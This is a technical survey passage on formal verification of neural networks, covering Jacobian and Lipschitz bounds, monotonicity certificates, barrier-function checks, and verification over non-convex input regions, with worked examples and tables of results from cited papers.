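In the small network, the derivative of the output with respect to each of the two neurons is 1, so its sign is known. In a deeper network, the derivative with respect to a hidden neuron depends on switches in later layers and may be positive for some inputs and negative for others. Let J now stand for one such derivative, with L ≤ J ≤ U throughout the region. The next step of the chain rule multiplies J by the neuron's own switch s, and the product of these two unknowns is not linear.

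Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, found a simple way to enclose it. For a given J, the product sJ can be anything between 0 and J, so

min(J, 0) ≤ sJ ≤ max(J, 0).

The upper limit is ReLU(J), and the lower limit is the same graph turned upside down and back to front, −ReLU(−J). Relaxing these two ReLUs means drawing the line between the end points of each graph. If L < 0 < U, this gives

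|L|(J − U)/(U − L) ≤ sJ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

If J cannot change sign, the limits on sJ are already straight lines. For example, if J is positive, then 0 ≤ sJ ≤ J. Shi and colleagues proved that no other pair of straight lines encloses sJ more tightly for the same L and U.

RecurJac is older and uses flat lines when the sign is unknown: L ≤ sJ ≤ U. On a graph of sJ against J, the sloped lines enclose exactly half the area that the flat ones do. A more important difference is that a flat line discards J, so nothing can cancel later. Suppose that x feeds two neurons, each with weight 1. The first is unstable and the second is always on, and the derivatives of the output with respect to them are J and −J, with J between −1 and 1. The derivative with respect to x is then sJ − J. RecurJac bounds both terms by 1, so its total is 2. With the sloped line,

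sJ − J ≤ (J + 1)/2 − J = (1 − J)/2 ≤ 1,

and 1 is the largest value that sJ − J can take. The sloped lines help for the same reason that backward substitution improves on interval arithmetic for outputs.

RecurJac keeps the dependence when the sign is known. The sign determines which value of the switch is the worst case, so RecurJac fixes the switch at that value, merges the two neighbouring weight matrices into one, and continues with a network that has one layer fewer. This recursion was its advance over Fast-Lip, an earlier method for ReLU networks that bounds the Jacobian layer by layer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the recursion multiplies the amount of computation by at most the number of layers, and at small radii it lowered the Lipschitz bound by up to two orders of magnitude.

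The complete method of Shi and colleagues first uses ordinary relaxation to find the range of every neuron's input, which determines which switches are fixed. It then finds a range for each intermediate derivative, starting from the output. To bound the norm, it replaces each absolute value with the straight line joining the ends of its graph. It can also use branch and bound to split unstable neurons, setting a neuron's switch to 0 in one subproblem and 1 in the other.

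Without splitting, this method does no better than entry-by-entry bounds on the small network. The line for |s1 + s2| over [0, 2] is s1 + s2 itself, and the line for |s1 − s2| over [−1, 1] is the constant 1, so the bound is s1 + s2 + 1 ≤ 3. Each line is optimal for its own absolute value, but bounding the two separately ignores the fact that the entries never reach their maxima together. A single split on s1 lowers the bound to 2. With s1 = 1, both entries are nonnegative and sum to (1 + s2) + (1 − s2) = 2. With s1 = 0, the norm is 2·s2, which is at most 2.

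### The 2022 experiments

Shi and colleagues compared their method with the layer product, RecurJac, LipMIP, LipBaB and LipSDP. LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's exact method, encodes each on-or-off choice as an integer variable and returns the best upper bound found so far if it runs out of time. LipBaB is also exact if it finishes, but it combines branch and bound with interval arithmetic, so it has to split more often. LipSDP uses semidefinite programming to bound the constant for straight-line distance. Converting that bound to ℓ∞ multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 4 for the 16 inputs used here, so Shi and colleagues include LipSDP only for reference.

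On the smallest network, with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, LipMIP found the exact constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds, and LipBaB, the fastest exact method, took 3 seconds. The new method gave 12.28 in 7 seconds without splitting and reached 12.13 with splitting. RecurJac gave 12.38, LipSDP 21.49 and the layer product 24.31.

The methods differed much more on larger regions. These are the bounds for a network with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, by the radius of the region:

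| Method | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |
| LipSDP | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 | 27.27 |
| LipMIP | 15.49 | 15.71 | 102.64 (timed out) | 244.47 (timed out) |
| LipBaB | 15.49 | 17.13 | 30.59 | 56.03 |
| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
| Shi and colleagues, no splitting | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| Shi and colleagues, with splitting | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |

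At radius 0.01, every local method returned the exact value. At 0.2, most of the local bounds were worse than the layer product, which holds for all inputs and takes almost no time to compute. Even with a minute of splitting, the new method only just beat the layer product, and LipSDP gave the best bound despite the unfavourable conversion. Shi and colleagues reply that a region of that size is hardly local. That is a fair defence of the method, but a safety argument usually needs the larger region. All these bounds are sound, so a user can run several methods and keep the smallest bound.

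Depth has a similar effect. With eight layers of 32 neurons, RecurJac's bound was 195, above the layer product of 181. The new method's bound was 36 without splitting and 30 with it, and LipSDP's was 49 after half an hour. But on a two-layer network, RecurJac's bound of 15.45 was slightly tighter than the new method's 16.00 before splitting. The optimality theorem applies to the lines for one switch given the same ranges, so it does not guarantee that one complete program will always give a tighter bound than another.

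The larger tests used image classifiers, and each figure is an average over 100 test images:

| Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues, no splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected, 20 neurons per hidden layer | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 |
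| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 |

RecurJac's own software could not handle the CIFAR-10 networks, so Shi and colleagues computed those figures by using RecurJac's flat lines in their own program. Splitting lowered the bound for the fully connected digit network from 688 to 397. A minute of splitting lowered the bound for the convolutional digit network only from 5,473 to 5,459, probably because a few splits make little difference when so many neurons are unstable.

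### What a bound of a million is worth

For the last network in the table, the new method took about 30 seconds to compute a bound almost 350 times smaller than the layer product. This bound may still be too large to be useful. Shi and colleagues report neither the radius of the region nor the typical size of the network's scores, so judging its usefulness requires assumptions.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, as is common for stored images, and the bound holds over at least one step. If every pixel changes by one step, the bound allows each class score to move by 1,049,448/255, or about 4,100. Two scores can move in opposite directions, so the margin between them could shrink by about 8,200. The certificate therefore doesn't cover even the smallest change possible in a stored image unless the winning class leads by more than about 8,200. With a lead of 10, which would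 be a comfortable margin for many classifiers, the certificate covers changes of up to about 1/800 of a step per pixel.

Under the same assumptions, the bound of 397 for the small digit network would certify small changes, of about three steps per pixel. The bound for the convolutional digit network would certify only about a quarter of a step, too little to cover a change of even one step.

We cannot tell how much of the million is looseness in the bound, because the comparison does not include a lower bound, such as the steepest slope among sampled points. The networks also had ordinary training, which did nothing to keep their slopes small. Shi and colleagues say their method has difficulty with deeper networks, those with tens of convolutional layers.

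Derivative bounds have done better on shallow networks. Zhang and colleagues used them to certify digit classifiers with 1,024 neurons per layer against changes that would turn the correct class into the runner-up. For a three-layer network, RecurJac certified an average change of 0.0226 per pixel, or nearly six of the 255 steps, compared with 0.0180 for Fast-Lip. After training against attacks of size 0.3, the certified average rose to 0.116 for the three-layer network, but was only 0.074 for a four-layer network trained in the same way. The extra layer reduced the certified change by more than a third, although that does not show that the network itself was less robust.

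They also used a refinement that avoids applying the worst slope in the region to the entire distance. If L(t) is the Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius t around the input, the output at distance R can differ from the output at the centre by at most

∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt,

which is never more than L(R)·R. In the small network, take the centre (−0.5, 0) and a radius of 0.5. Both neurons are off until t reaches 0.25, so L(t) is 0 up to there and 2 from then on. The simple product is 2 × 0.5 = 1, but the integral is 0.5, which is exactly how far the output can rise. In practice, Zhang and colleagues divided the distance into 30 intervals and used each interval's largest constant, so the result remained a proof.

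### Certifying a direction

Many requirements concern the sign of a derivative. A designer may want a loan score never to fall as the applicant's savings rise, or a component's predicted wear never to fall as its load increases. This property is called monotonicity. If the lower bound on the output's partial derivative with respect to an input is at least 0 throughout the region, the output cannot fall when that input rises and the others stay the same. An upper bound of at most 0 proves that the output cannot rise under the same conditions.

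Shi and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset of census records, using a network with 512 neurons in each hidden layer to predict whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they let one feature range from its lowest to highest value in the data, kept the others fixed, and tried to prove that the score for high income always rises with that feature.

| Feature | Certified as rising, RecurJac | Certified as rising, Shi and colleagues |
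|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method certified a falling score for anyone. For the 60 people without a certificate for age, the score may fall somewhere, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it rises. Missing certificates therefore don't show that the network failed to learn monotonicity. Showing that would require a pair of inputs for which the score moves the wrong way. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gain and loss, but this does not follow from the low figures for those features.

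Such pairs would have been easy to look for because only one input varied at a time. The records give age in whole years, so running the network once at each age would have settled the practical question for each person. A derivative certificate is much more valuable when several inputs vary together.

If one partial derivative is always positive or always negative over a region, the region contains no stationary point, where the whole gradient would be zero. Zhang and colleagues used this to study digit-recognition networks with 2 to 10 layers. They proved that the two-layer network had no stationary points anywhere. For deeper networks, they could rule out stationary points only within some radius of each image, and that radius shrank steadily as the number of layers grew.

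### Smooth activation functions

For a smooth function such as tanh, the switch becomes a slope that varies gradually with the neuron's input. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and decreases on both sides, so if the input lies between −0.5 and 1, the slope ranges from 0.42 (at an input of 1) to 1 (at an input of 0). RecurJac finds the slope's range this way for tanh, the sigmoid and similar functions. Shi and colleagues' lines also extend to such functions if the slope's actual range replaces [0, 1].

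Slopes are easier to bound over small regions when the activation function is smooth. As the region shrinks around a point, the range of a tanh neuron's slope shrinks to a single value, but a ReLU neuron whose kink passes through that point keeps the full range [0, 1] however small the region becomes.

But a range for the slope does not record which inputs produce which slopes. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, retain that connection by bounding each slope between two linear functions of the neuron's input. The chain rule then multiplies quantities that both depend on the network's input, so the method needs linear bounds on a product. It uses the McCormick relaxation, a standard tool from optimisation. If a ≥ a₋ and b ≥ b₋, then (a − a₋)(b − b₋) cannot be negative, and multiplying out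 gives

ab ≥ a₋b + b₋a − a₋b₋.

The upper limits a₊ and b₊ give a second inequality in the same way, ab ≥ a₊b + b₊a − a₊b₊. Any weighted average of the two inequalities is also valid. If a is a ReLU's switch between 0 and 1 and b is the derivative J, one such average cancels the terms in the switch and leaves Shi and colleagues' lower line. Vertovec and colleagues weight the inequalities equally and note that one could instead optimise the weights, as α-CROWN optimises its slopes.

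The method works backward from the last layer to the first and bounds each partial derivative above and below by linear functions of the network's input. Unlike a single number, these functions can be used to see where in the region the derivative may be large.

### Certificates for control and physics

Vertovec and colleagues needed these bounds to check control barrier functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system can stay safe. A barrier function assigns a number to every state of the system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and the number must be negative at every unsafe state. Wherever it is zero or positive, at least one permitted control action must limit how fast it falls, and that limit must shrink to zero as the number does. A system that starts in a state with a non-negative value can then always remain in such states.

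The barrier function's rate of change is its gradient multiplied by the system's velocity. When the function is a neural network, checking the condition therefore requires a bound on the network's derivatives. Vertovec and colleagues combine their gradient bounds with linear bounds on the equations of motion. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and split a piece along its longest edge if they cannot prove or refute the condition there using these bounds.

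They compared this with dReal, a solver that works on the exact nonlinear formula, using the same tanh networks. On two problems with two layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820. On two others, including one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, their method finished in 25 and 145 seconds, but dReal timed out. Their method's hardest problem needed 36 minutes and more than three million pieces, although that network also had only two layers of 64 neurons. The difficulty depends heavily on the system and the shape of the condition, as well as on the size of the network. The proof assumes that the equations of motion describe the real system.

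Physics-informed neural networks need derivative bounds for a different reason. These networks are trained to satisfy a differential equation, and the residual is the amount by which they fail to satisfy it at a given point. For the equation u′ = −u, the residual is u′ + u. If the network has the right starting value and its residual never exceeds 0.01 in size, its error at any later time is also at most 0.01, because this equation damps errors. Sampling the residual can't justify this conclusion, because the residual could be larger between the sampled points.

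∂-CROWN, which Francisco Eiras and five co-authors published in 2024, proves worst-case limits on such residuals. It extends CROWN from outputs to derivatives and uses McCormick relaxations. According to Vertovec and colleagues, it needs an additional forward pass through the network, which their formulation avoids.

In *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026) bound integrals over a region rather than the worst case. These integrals combine the sizes of the output and its first and second derivatives, which is how mathematicians usually measure the error of an approximate solution to a differential equation. Their method, AdaQuad, divides the region into boxes, uses interval arithmetic to find upper and lower limits on each box, and adds these into an upper and a lower total. It then refines the boxes that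 contribute most to the gap between the totals. They prove that the gap shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. Their experiments cover one and two dimensions, and the number of boxes needed can grow rapidly with more inputs.

An integral can be small even if the slope is very steep in a tiny part of the region. In the small network, the norm of the Jacobian is 0 on a quarter of the box and 2 on the rest, so its average is 1.5, below the true worst case of 2. A certified average is therefore more useful for assessing a simulation's overall accuracy than for assessing how it behaves on its worst input.

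## Input regions that are not convex

The bounds in the previous two sections hold over convex regions, mostly boxes and balls. But the inputs that a working system can receive often form a region with slanted faces, holes or curved edges.

An input region can have holes where engineers exclude some states from a requirement. For example, a speed limit for a spacecraft approaching a station might apply everywhere except in a small docking zone. A region can also have slanted faces, because a controller may change mode when a weighted sum of position and speed crosses a threshold. Each mode may cover a convex region, but a requirement that applies in several modes covers the union of those regions, which may not be convex.

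Physical laws also rule out many combinations of inputs. The pressure and temperature of gas in a sealed tank rise together, so real readings lie in a narrow slanted strip. Readings of voltage, current and power lie on the curved surface where power equals voltage times current. Rotating an object in a photograph moves the image along a curve in the space of pixel values. The average of two images on that curve is a double exposure, which no rotation produces.

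When an input region is not convex, a box around it can be much too large, a single linear bound cannot separate it from its convex hull, and a derivative bound may not limit how much the output differs between two inputs.

### A box that is too large

Suppose the inputs of the small network must satisfy |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1, which is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The smallest box around the diamond is [−1, 1]² again, so a verifier that accepts only boxes returns the old bound, y ≤ 3, although the true maximum over the diamond is 2, at (1, 0).

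On the diamond, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −1 and 1, half the range they had on the box. The upper line for each ReLU becomes z/2 + 1/2, and backward substitution gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2,

which is exact. All of this improvement comes from the narrower ranges of the neurons. If the verifier kept the bound it had derived for the box, y ≤ x1 + 2, and used the diamond only for concretisation, it would still get 3, because x1 reaches 1 in the diamond too. For other bounds the last step matters more. The maximum of x1 + x2, for instance, is 2 on the box but 1 on the diamond.

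The mismatch between a region and the smallest box that contains it can be arbitrarily large. For example, the strip where x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.01 covers about 1% of the box, but no smaller box contains it because it runs from corner to corner. Branch and bound can split the box into smaller ones, but these can only approximate a slanted edge in steps.

### The convex hull sets the limit

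The convex hull of a region is the smallest convex set that contains it. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points in the region, and a linear function's value there is the same weighted average of its values at those points. A linear function therefore has the same maximum and minimum over the hull as over the region.

Let R be the part of the small network's box where x1 + x2 ≥ 1 or x1 − x2 ≥ 1. It consists of two triangles that touch at (1, 0). At every point in R, at least one neuron outputs 1 or more, so y ≥ 1. But R contains (0, 1) and (0, −1), so its convex hull contains their midpoint, (0, 0), where y is 0.

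A verifier derives its linear lower bound over a box that contains R and therefore also contains the hull. The bound must hold at (0, 0), so its value there is at most 0. Because the bound is linear, its minimum over R equals its minimum over the hull, so it can prove at most y ≥ 0. The linear bound y ≥ 1 holds throughout R, but no sound relaxation over the whole box can produce it because it is false at (0, 0).

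Bounding each triangle separately solves the problem. Where x1 + x2 ≥ 1, the first neuron is always on and the second outputs at least 0, so y ≥ x1 + x2 ≥ 1. In the other triangle, y ≥ x1 − x2 ≥ 1 for the same reason.

Cutting the box at x2 = 0 works equally well, because each half then contains one triangle and, at most, the corner it shares with the other. The verifier must still use the slanted edge when it concretises. It could never prove y ≥ 1 with boxes alone, because any box that contains a segment of the edge between (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) also contains points just outside R where y is below 1. Proving even y ≥ 0.99 with boxes alone would take about a hundred of them.

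Removing a hole that lies strictly inside a convex region does not change a linear bound, because the convex hull of the remaining region still includes the hole. A single linear bound therefore proves the property on the remaining region only if the property also holds inside the hole.

### When a small slope allows a large difference

An output bound holds for each input separately, so the region can have any shape. A Lipschitz bound compares two inputs, and the usual proof integrates the derivative along the straight line between them. If part of that line lies outside the region, a bound on the derivative within the region does not apply there.

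Consider a network with one input,

f(x) = 10·ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x − 0.1),

on a region made of two intervals, [−1, 0) and (0.1, 1]. The output is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, so the slope is 0 throughout the region. A verifier could correctly prove a derivative bound of 0. Yet the inputs −0.01 and 0.11 are only 0.12 apart, and their outputs differ by 1. The Lipschitz constant of f on this region is 10.

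Shi and colleagues state that the step from the Jacobian to the Lipschitz constant holds for any open set. This example contradicts that claim once we remove the end points −1 and 1 to make the set open. Their experiments are unaffected because they use only ℓ∞ balls, which are convex.

Monotonicity certificates can fail in the same way. The function x − f(x) has slope 1 on both intervals, so its derivative is positive throughout the region, but the function's value falls from about 0 to about −0.9 across the gap.

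If the region is connected, the derivative bound still limits the output difference between two points, but the limit depends on the length of a path inside the region instead of the straight-line distance. Suppose a plane region has a square hole. A path from the middle of one side of the hole to the middle of the opposite side must go around the hole, so it is at least twice as long as the straight line. No other pair of points next to the hole has a larger ratio, so a slope of at most L guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 2L there. The ratio can be much larger for a long thin hole. If the hole is 1 wide and 20 long, the shortest path between the middles of the long sides is 21 times the straight-line distance.

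A safe alternative is to bound the derivative over the convex hull. This gives the correct bound of 10 for f. In general, the hull may include steep slopes at inputs that never occur, which makes the bound looser than necessary.

### Adding slanted constraints during the search

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast way to use slanted linear constraints inside branch and bound. The method can tighten the bounds on any neuron as well as the final bound. It is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN.

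With a single constraint, the calculation needs only one multiplier. Suppose the verifier wants the largest value of x1 − x2 in the triangle of R where x1 + x2 ≥ 1. On the whole box the answer would be 2. Since x1 + x2 − 1 is never negative in the triangle, adding a non-negative multiple β of it can only raise the expression:

x1 − x2 ≤ x1 − x2 + β(x1 + x2 − 1) = (1 + β)x1 + (β − 1)x2 − β.

The maximum of the right-hand side over the box is (1 + β) + |β − 1| − β. This equals 2 − β when β ≤ 1 and β when β ≥ 1, so it is smallest at β = 1. The resulting bound, x1 − x2 ≤ 1, is the exact maximum over the triangle.

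With any number of inputs, the bound is still a piecewise linear function of β, with one bend for each input where that input's coefficient changes sign. The algorithm sorts the bends and finds the one where the bound stops improving. The amount of computation grows slightly faster than the number of inputs, and a graphics processor can do it for many neurons and subproblems at once.

When there are several constraints, the algorithm takes them one at a time and fixes each multiplier before moving to the next. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, but a single pass can miss the best combination. Zhou and colleagues accept this because a single pass is faster. In their comparison, a commercial linear-program solver limited to ten iterations was about 880 times slower per round, and both approaches had average errors below 0.001.

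This procedure is called complete clipping. Relaxed clipping takes less computation and shrinks the input box instead. For the triangle where x1 + x2 ≥ 1, neither input can be negative, so the box shrinks to [0, 1]². The smaller box tightens the bounds on every neuron with almost no extra computation, but relaxed clipping discards the slanted edge. On the smaller box, x1 + x2 ranges over [0, 2], while complete clipping finds the correct range, [1, 2].

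Branch and bound produces suitable constraints as a by-product. Suppose an output must stay non-negative and the verifier has found a linear lower bound for it. The property holds wherever that bound is non-negative, so the verifier only needs to check the part of the box where the bound is negative. Splitting a neuron also gives a constraint, because in the half where the neuron's input is at least 0, the linear upper bound on that input must also be at least 0.

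Having fewer subproblems does not always save time. On a benchmark of controllers with stability proofs, complete clipping needed 5.3 million subproblems and took 84 seconds, while relaxed clipping needed 92.4 million and took only 99 seconds. On another benchmark, which uses networks from computer systems such as databases, complete clipping again needed fewer subproblems but took longer, at 2,846 seconds compared with 1,194 for relaxed clipping.

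Clipping helped most on regions with curved edges. Zhou and colleagues tested controllers for a simulated quadrotor drone, where the property had to hold inside both a large box and a level set, the set of states where a given function stays below a threshold. For one controller, the verifier without clipping ran out of time after three days, but it finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

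Clipping requires every constraint to hold at once, so linear constraints always define a convex set. The region R does not fit this form because it requires only that one constraint or the other hold.

### Fitting the last step to a union of polytopes

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2027) handle such unions in *Fit-LRP* by changing only the concretisation step. Their paper is a November 2026 preprint still under review, and all the results below are from their own tests.

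The region is a union of K polytopes, and the aim is to prove that a function stays below 0 on it. For a given box, an existing verifier supplies a linear upper bound A·x + c. Fit-LRP then solves one linear program for each polytope,

zᵢ = max (A·x + c) over all x in both polytope i and the box,

and takes the largest zᵢ as the bound. If no polytope meets the box, the algorithm discards the box. If the largest zᵢ is negative, the property holds in that part of the region. Otherwise, the algorithm evaluates the function itself at the point where the bound is largest. If the function is 0 or more there, that point is a counterexample. If not, the bound was too loose, and the algorithm cuts the box in half along its longest side and tries again.

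The programs are small because they have one variable per system input, four or eight in the tests, and do not involve the hidden neurons.

Together, the K programs find the maximum of the linear bound over the convex hull of the part of the region inside the box, without constructing that hull. To prove a lower bound, Fit-LRP would instead solve for minima over the same hull. It therefore cannot prove y ≥ 1 on R with its first box. It needs one cut at x2 = 0, after which the slanted edge in each half gives the exact answer.

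The first test is a standard benchmark in which a spacecraft approaches a docking station and must keep within a speed limit. The allowed positions form an octagon with a small docking box removed, and the allowed velocities form another octagon. Yarbrough and colleagues divide the positions into four tiles around the docking box and check eight conditions, one for each side of the velocity octagon. For the four diagonal sides, concretising the linear bound over the enclosing box gives +23.1, which does not prove the conditions. The bound's exact maximum over the region is −0.82, so Fit-LRP proves them without any splitting.

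The hole lies inside the octagon, so the bound has the same maximum with or without the hole. The proof therefore covers the docking box too, and the whole improvement from +23.1 to −0.82 came from the octagon's slanted sides.

The other two tests concern stability. A Lyapunov function is 0 at a target state and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system settles at the target. Here the function is a ReLU network, which divides the states into polytopes and is a linear function plus a constant on each one. The system does not move at the target, so the function cannot decrease there. The proof therefore leaves out a cube that extends 10⁻⁶ from the target in each direction, which makes the regions that touch the target non-convex.

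A neural network controls each of these systems, a robot arm with two joints and an epidemic spreading through a network of eight nodes. The Lyapunov function for the robot arm has 3,068 regions, of which 756 are non-convex. The one for the epidemic has 2,710 regions, of which 218 are non-convex.

| System | Method | Branches, total | Branches, hardest region | Total time (s) | Slowest region (s) |
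|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Clip-and-Verify, whole space, GPU | 21 | – | 7.5 | – |
| | Clip-and-Verify, by region | 28 | 6 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| | The same with Fit-LRP's last step | 8 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| | Fit-LRP with a simple search | 8 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Robot arm | Clip-and-Verify, whole space, GPU | 56.5 million | – | 27,205 | – |
| | Clip-and-Verify, by region | 303,942 | 36,372 | 9,701 | 103 |
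| | The same with Fit-LRP's last step | 167,795 | 2,198 | 8,806 | 12 |
| | Fit-LRP with a simple search | 135,290 | 1,853 | 8,253 | 8.9 |
| Epidemic | Clip-and-Verify, whole space, GPU | 127.3 million | – | 25,665 | – |
| | Clip-and-Verify, by region | 474,538 | 42,543 | 6,078 | 71 |
| | The same with Fit-LRP's last step | 366,869 | 38,125 | 5,791 | 63 |
| | Fit-LRP with a simple search | 38,356 | 909 | 4,178 | 4.8 |

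Except in the GPU rows, which are for a graphics processor, the total time is for a single processor core.

### What produced the gains

Most of the saving in total time comes from dividing the space into regions. On the robot arm, Fit-LRP was 3.3 times faster than the search of the whole space, but Clip-and-Verify was 2.8 times faster when it worked region by region. On the epidemic, the factors were 6.1 and 4.2. The hardware also changed from a graphics processor to a single core, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the division exactly.

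*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) explains why the division helps. Inside one region the Lyapunov function has a constant gradient, so the verifier only has to relax the equations of motion. A search of the whole space has to relax the network and the motion together, and the resulting bounds loosen quickly. The division also makes it easy to check that the Lyapunov function is positive, because a linear function on a polytope takes its minimum at a corner. However, somebody has to find the regions first, and a larger network can have far more of them. The Fit-LRP paper names this as a remaining difficulty.

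The effect of slanted faces is clearest in the hardest region of the robot arm. This region has 11 slanted faces, and the property holds by a margin of only 0.000053. Because the region is convex, Fit-LRP solves one linear program per box. Clip-and-Verify, which applies the constraints one at a time, needed 36,372 branches and 103 seconds. Replacing its last step with an exact linear program reduced these to 1,890 branches and 10.4 seconds.

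The headline result is a 47-fold reduction in branches on the hardest region of the epidemic case, from 42,543 to 909, but it compares two different search programs. When Yarbrough and colleagues changed only the last step of Clip-and-Verify, making it exact, that region still took 38,125 branches, a reduction of only 10%. They do not explain the rest of the difference, even though both programs choose their splits by the same rule.

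The tests provide little evidence about non-convexity. In the stability problems, the Lyapunov function has a positive lower bound on a region outside the excluded cube. Because the function is linear there, the same bound holds on the region's hull, so the hull does not contain the target either. The hull adds only points inside a cube two millionths wide. None of the tests has a large gap where the property clearly fails, like the one between the two triangles of R. Yarbrough and colleagues do not report separate results for the non-convex regions.

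### Curved regions in collision avoidance

Another approach is to replace a curved region with many simple pieces that together cover it and extend slightly beyond it. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) does this for a simplified research system that tells pilots to climb, descend or carry on when another aircraft approaches. The system uses nine small networks, one for each possible previous instruction, to choose the next instruction.

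An instruction is "safeable" if it avoids a collision or if switching to a stronger or opposite instruction a moment later would still avoid one. Julian and colleagues wanted to prove that the networks never give an unsafeable instruction when a safeable one exists. For each instruction, the region to check is the set of positions where that instruction is unsafeable but another is safeable. The region has curved edges because aircraft follow parabolas as they change their climb rate, and removing the positions where every instruction is unsafeable leaves it non-convex.

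They divided the range of climb rates into 100 steps and used the worst case within each. They then replaced each curve with short straight segments, using chords or tangents, whichever made the region larger. Finally, they cut the region into thin slices with one straight upper edge and one straight lower edge. Each slice became one query for Reluplex, an early exact verifier. If Reluplex finds no counterexample in the enlarged region, none exists in the true one.

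The 42,032 queries took 11 hours on nine threads, and 3,957 of them (9.4%, although the paper prints 9.14%) produced a counterexample. About two thirds of the counterexamples involved the instruction "clear of conflict", which tells the pilot that no action is necessary. In one example, the network gave this instruction over a large area when a collision was imminent.

A counterexample could in principle lie in the added margin rather than in the true region. To test this, Julian and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with segments of five different lengths, and with straight edges drawn inside the curves as well as outside. They found 1,476 counterexamples every time, so the straight edges did not cause them.

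Many of the other failures came from the requirement itself. In some situations, the region where climbing is unsafeable meets the region where descending is unsafeable at a single point. A network could satisfy the requirement only by switching instructions at exactly that point. A trained approximation will always miss it slightly, so a more accurate description of the region would not have solved the problem. Julian and colleagues conclude that the requirement is too strict and propose checking only positions where at least two instructions are safeable.

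### Sets that can bend

Some verifiers avoid straight-edged pieces by using more flexible sets. Many of these sets extend the zonotope, which is a box that has been through a linear map. Each point of a zonotope has the form

c + ξ1·g1 + … + ξk·gk, with every ξ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the g's are fixed directions. A zonotope is always convex. The diamond of neuron inputs in the small network is one example.

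A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the ξ's, so its edges can curve. For example, the area under the curve h = t² for t from 0 to 1 consists of all points (t, s·t²) with s and t between 0 and 1. This area is not convex, but two parameters describe it exactly. Polynomial zonotopes suit aircraft that accelerate at a constant rate, because their altitude is a quadratic function of time. However, maximising a polynomial over a box is NP-hard in general, so verifiers usually compute an upper bound instead of the exact maximum.

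A hybrid zonotope restricts some of the ξ's to the values −1 and 1, and links the ξ's through linear equations. Each choice of values for the two-valued ξ's selects one convex piece, so b of them can describe up to 2ᵇ pieces. R needs only one two-valued ξ. A hybrid zonotope can also exactly represent the graph of a ReLU over a range that includes 0, which consists of two straight segments. A verifier can therefore carry a non-convex region through a ReLU network without relaxation error. However, every unstable neuron adds a two-valued ξ, and finding the largest output requires solving the same kind of whole-number problem as the exact verifiers do, with the same exponential worst case.

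*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on nonlinear systems controlled by neural networks, builds a non-convex enclosure from a grid. Each grid point has a lower and an upper value. The method divides the grid into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and takes the convex hull of the values at each triangle's corners. The union of these hulls can follow a curved function much more closely than a single polytope, but the number of grid points grows rapidly with the number of inputs.

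Non-convex regions also appear when a verifier starts from the requirement and looks for the inputs that satisfy it. Chehade, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEVIS* that this set is often non-convex and may be disconnected. In the small network, the set where y ≥ 1 contains (0, 1) and (0, −1) but not their midpoint, (0, 0). LEVIS covers such a set with balls. For a chosen centre, it uses an exact solver to find the nearest input that violates the requirement, and the distance to that input is the ball's radius. The ball around (1, 0), for instance, has radius 0.5 under the ℓ∞ distance, because y is at least 2·x1 everywhere. The method then moves the centre and repeats the search to cover more of the set.

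Björklund and colleagues build a similar set from polytopes. If a linear lower bound on the output margin is non-negative at some input, the requirement holds there, so each bound certifies a polytope of inputs. After splitting, the union of the certified polytopes can take almost any shape. These methods find a region where a guarantee holds, but that region may exclude inputs the system will receive.

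### Replacing the image with its parameters

Some changes to an image already form a box. For example, a sticker or a patch of sunlight on a traffic sign changes only a block of pixels. Björklund and colleagues model this by allowing any colour in each covered pixel. If the patch's position is unknown, the region becomes a union of boxes, one for each position. A 5 × 5 pixel patch in a 32 × 32 image has 784 possible positions, and a verifier can check each one separately.

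Rotations need a different method because they change most of the pixels together. The verifier can take the angle as its input, instead of the set of rotated images, and add the calculation of each rotated image to the front of the network. An interval of angles is a one-dimensional box, so the input region is convex.

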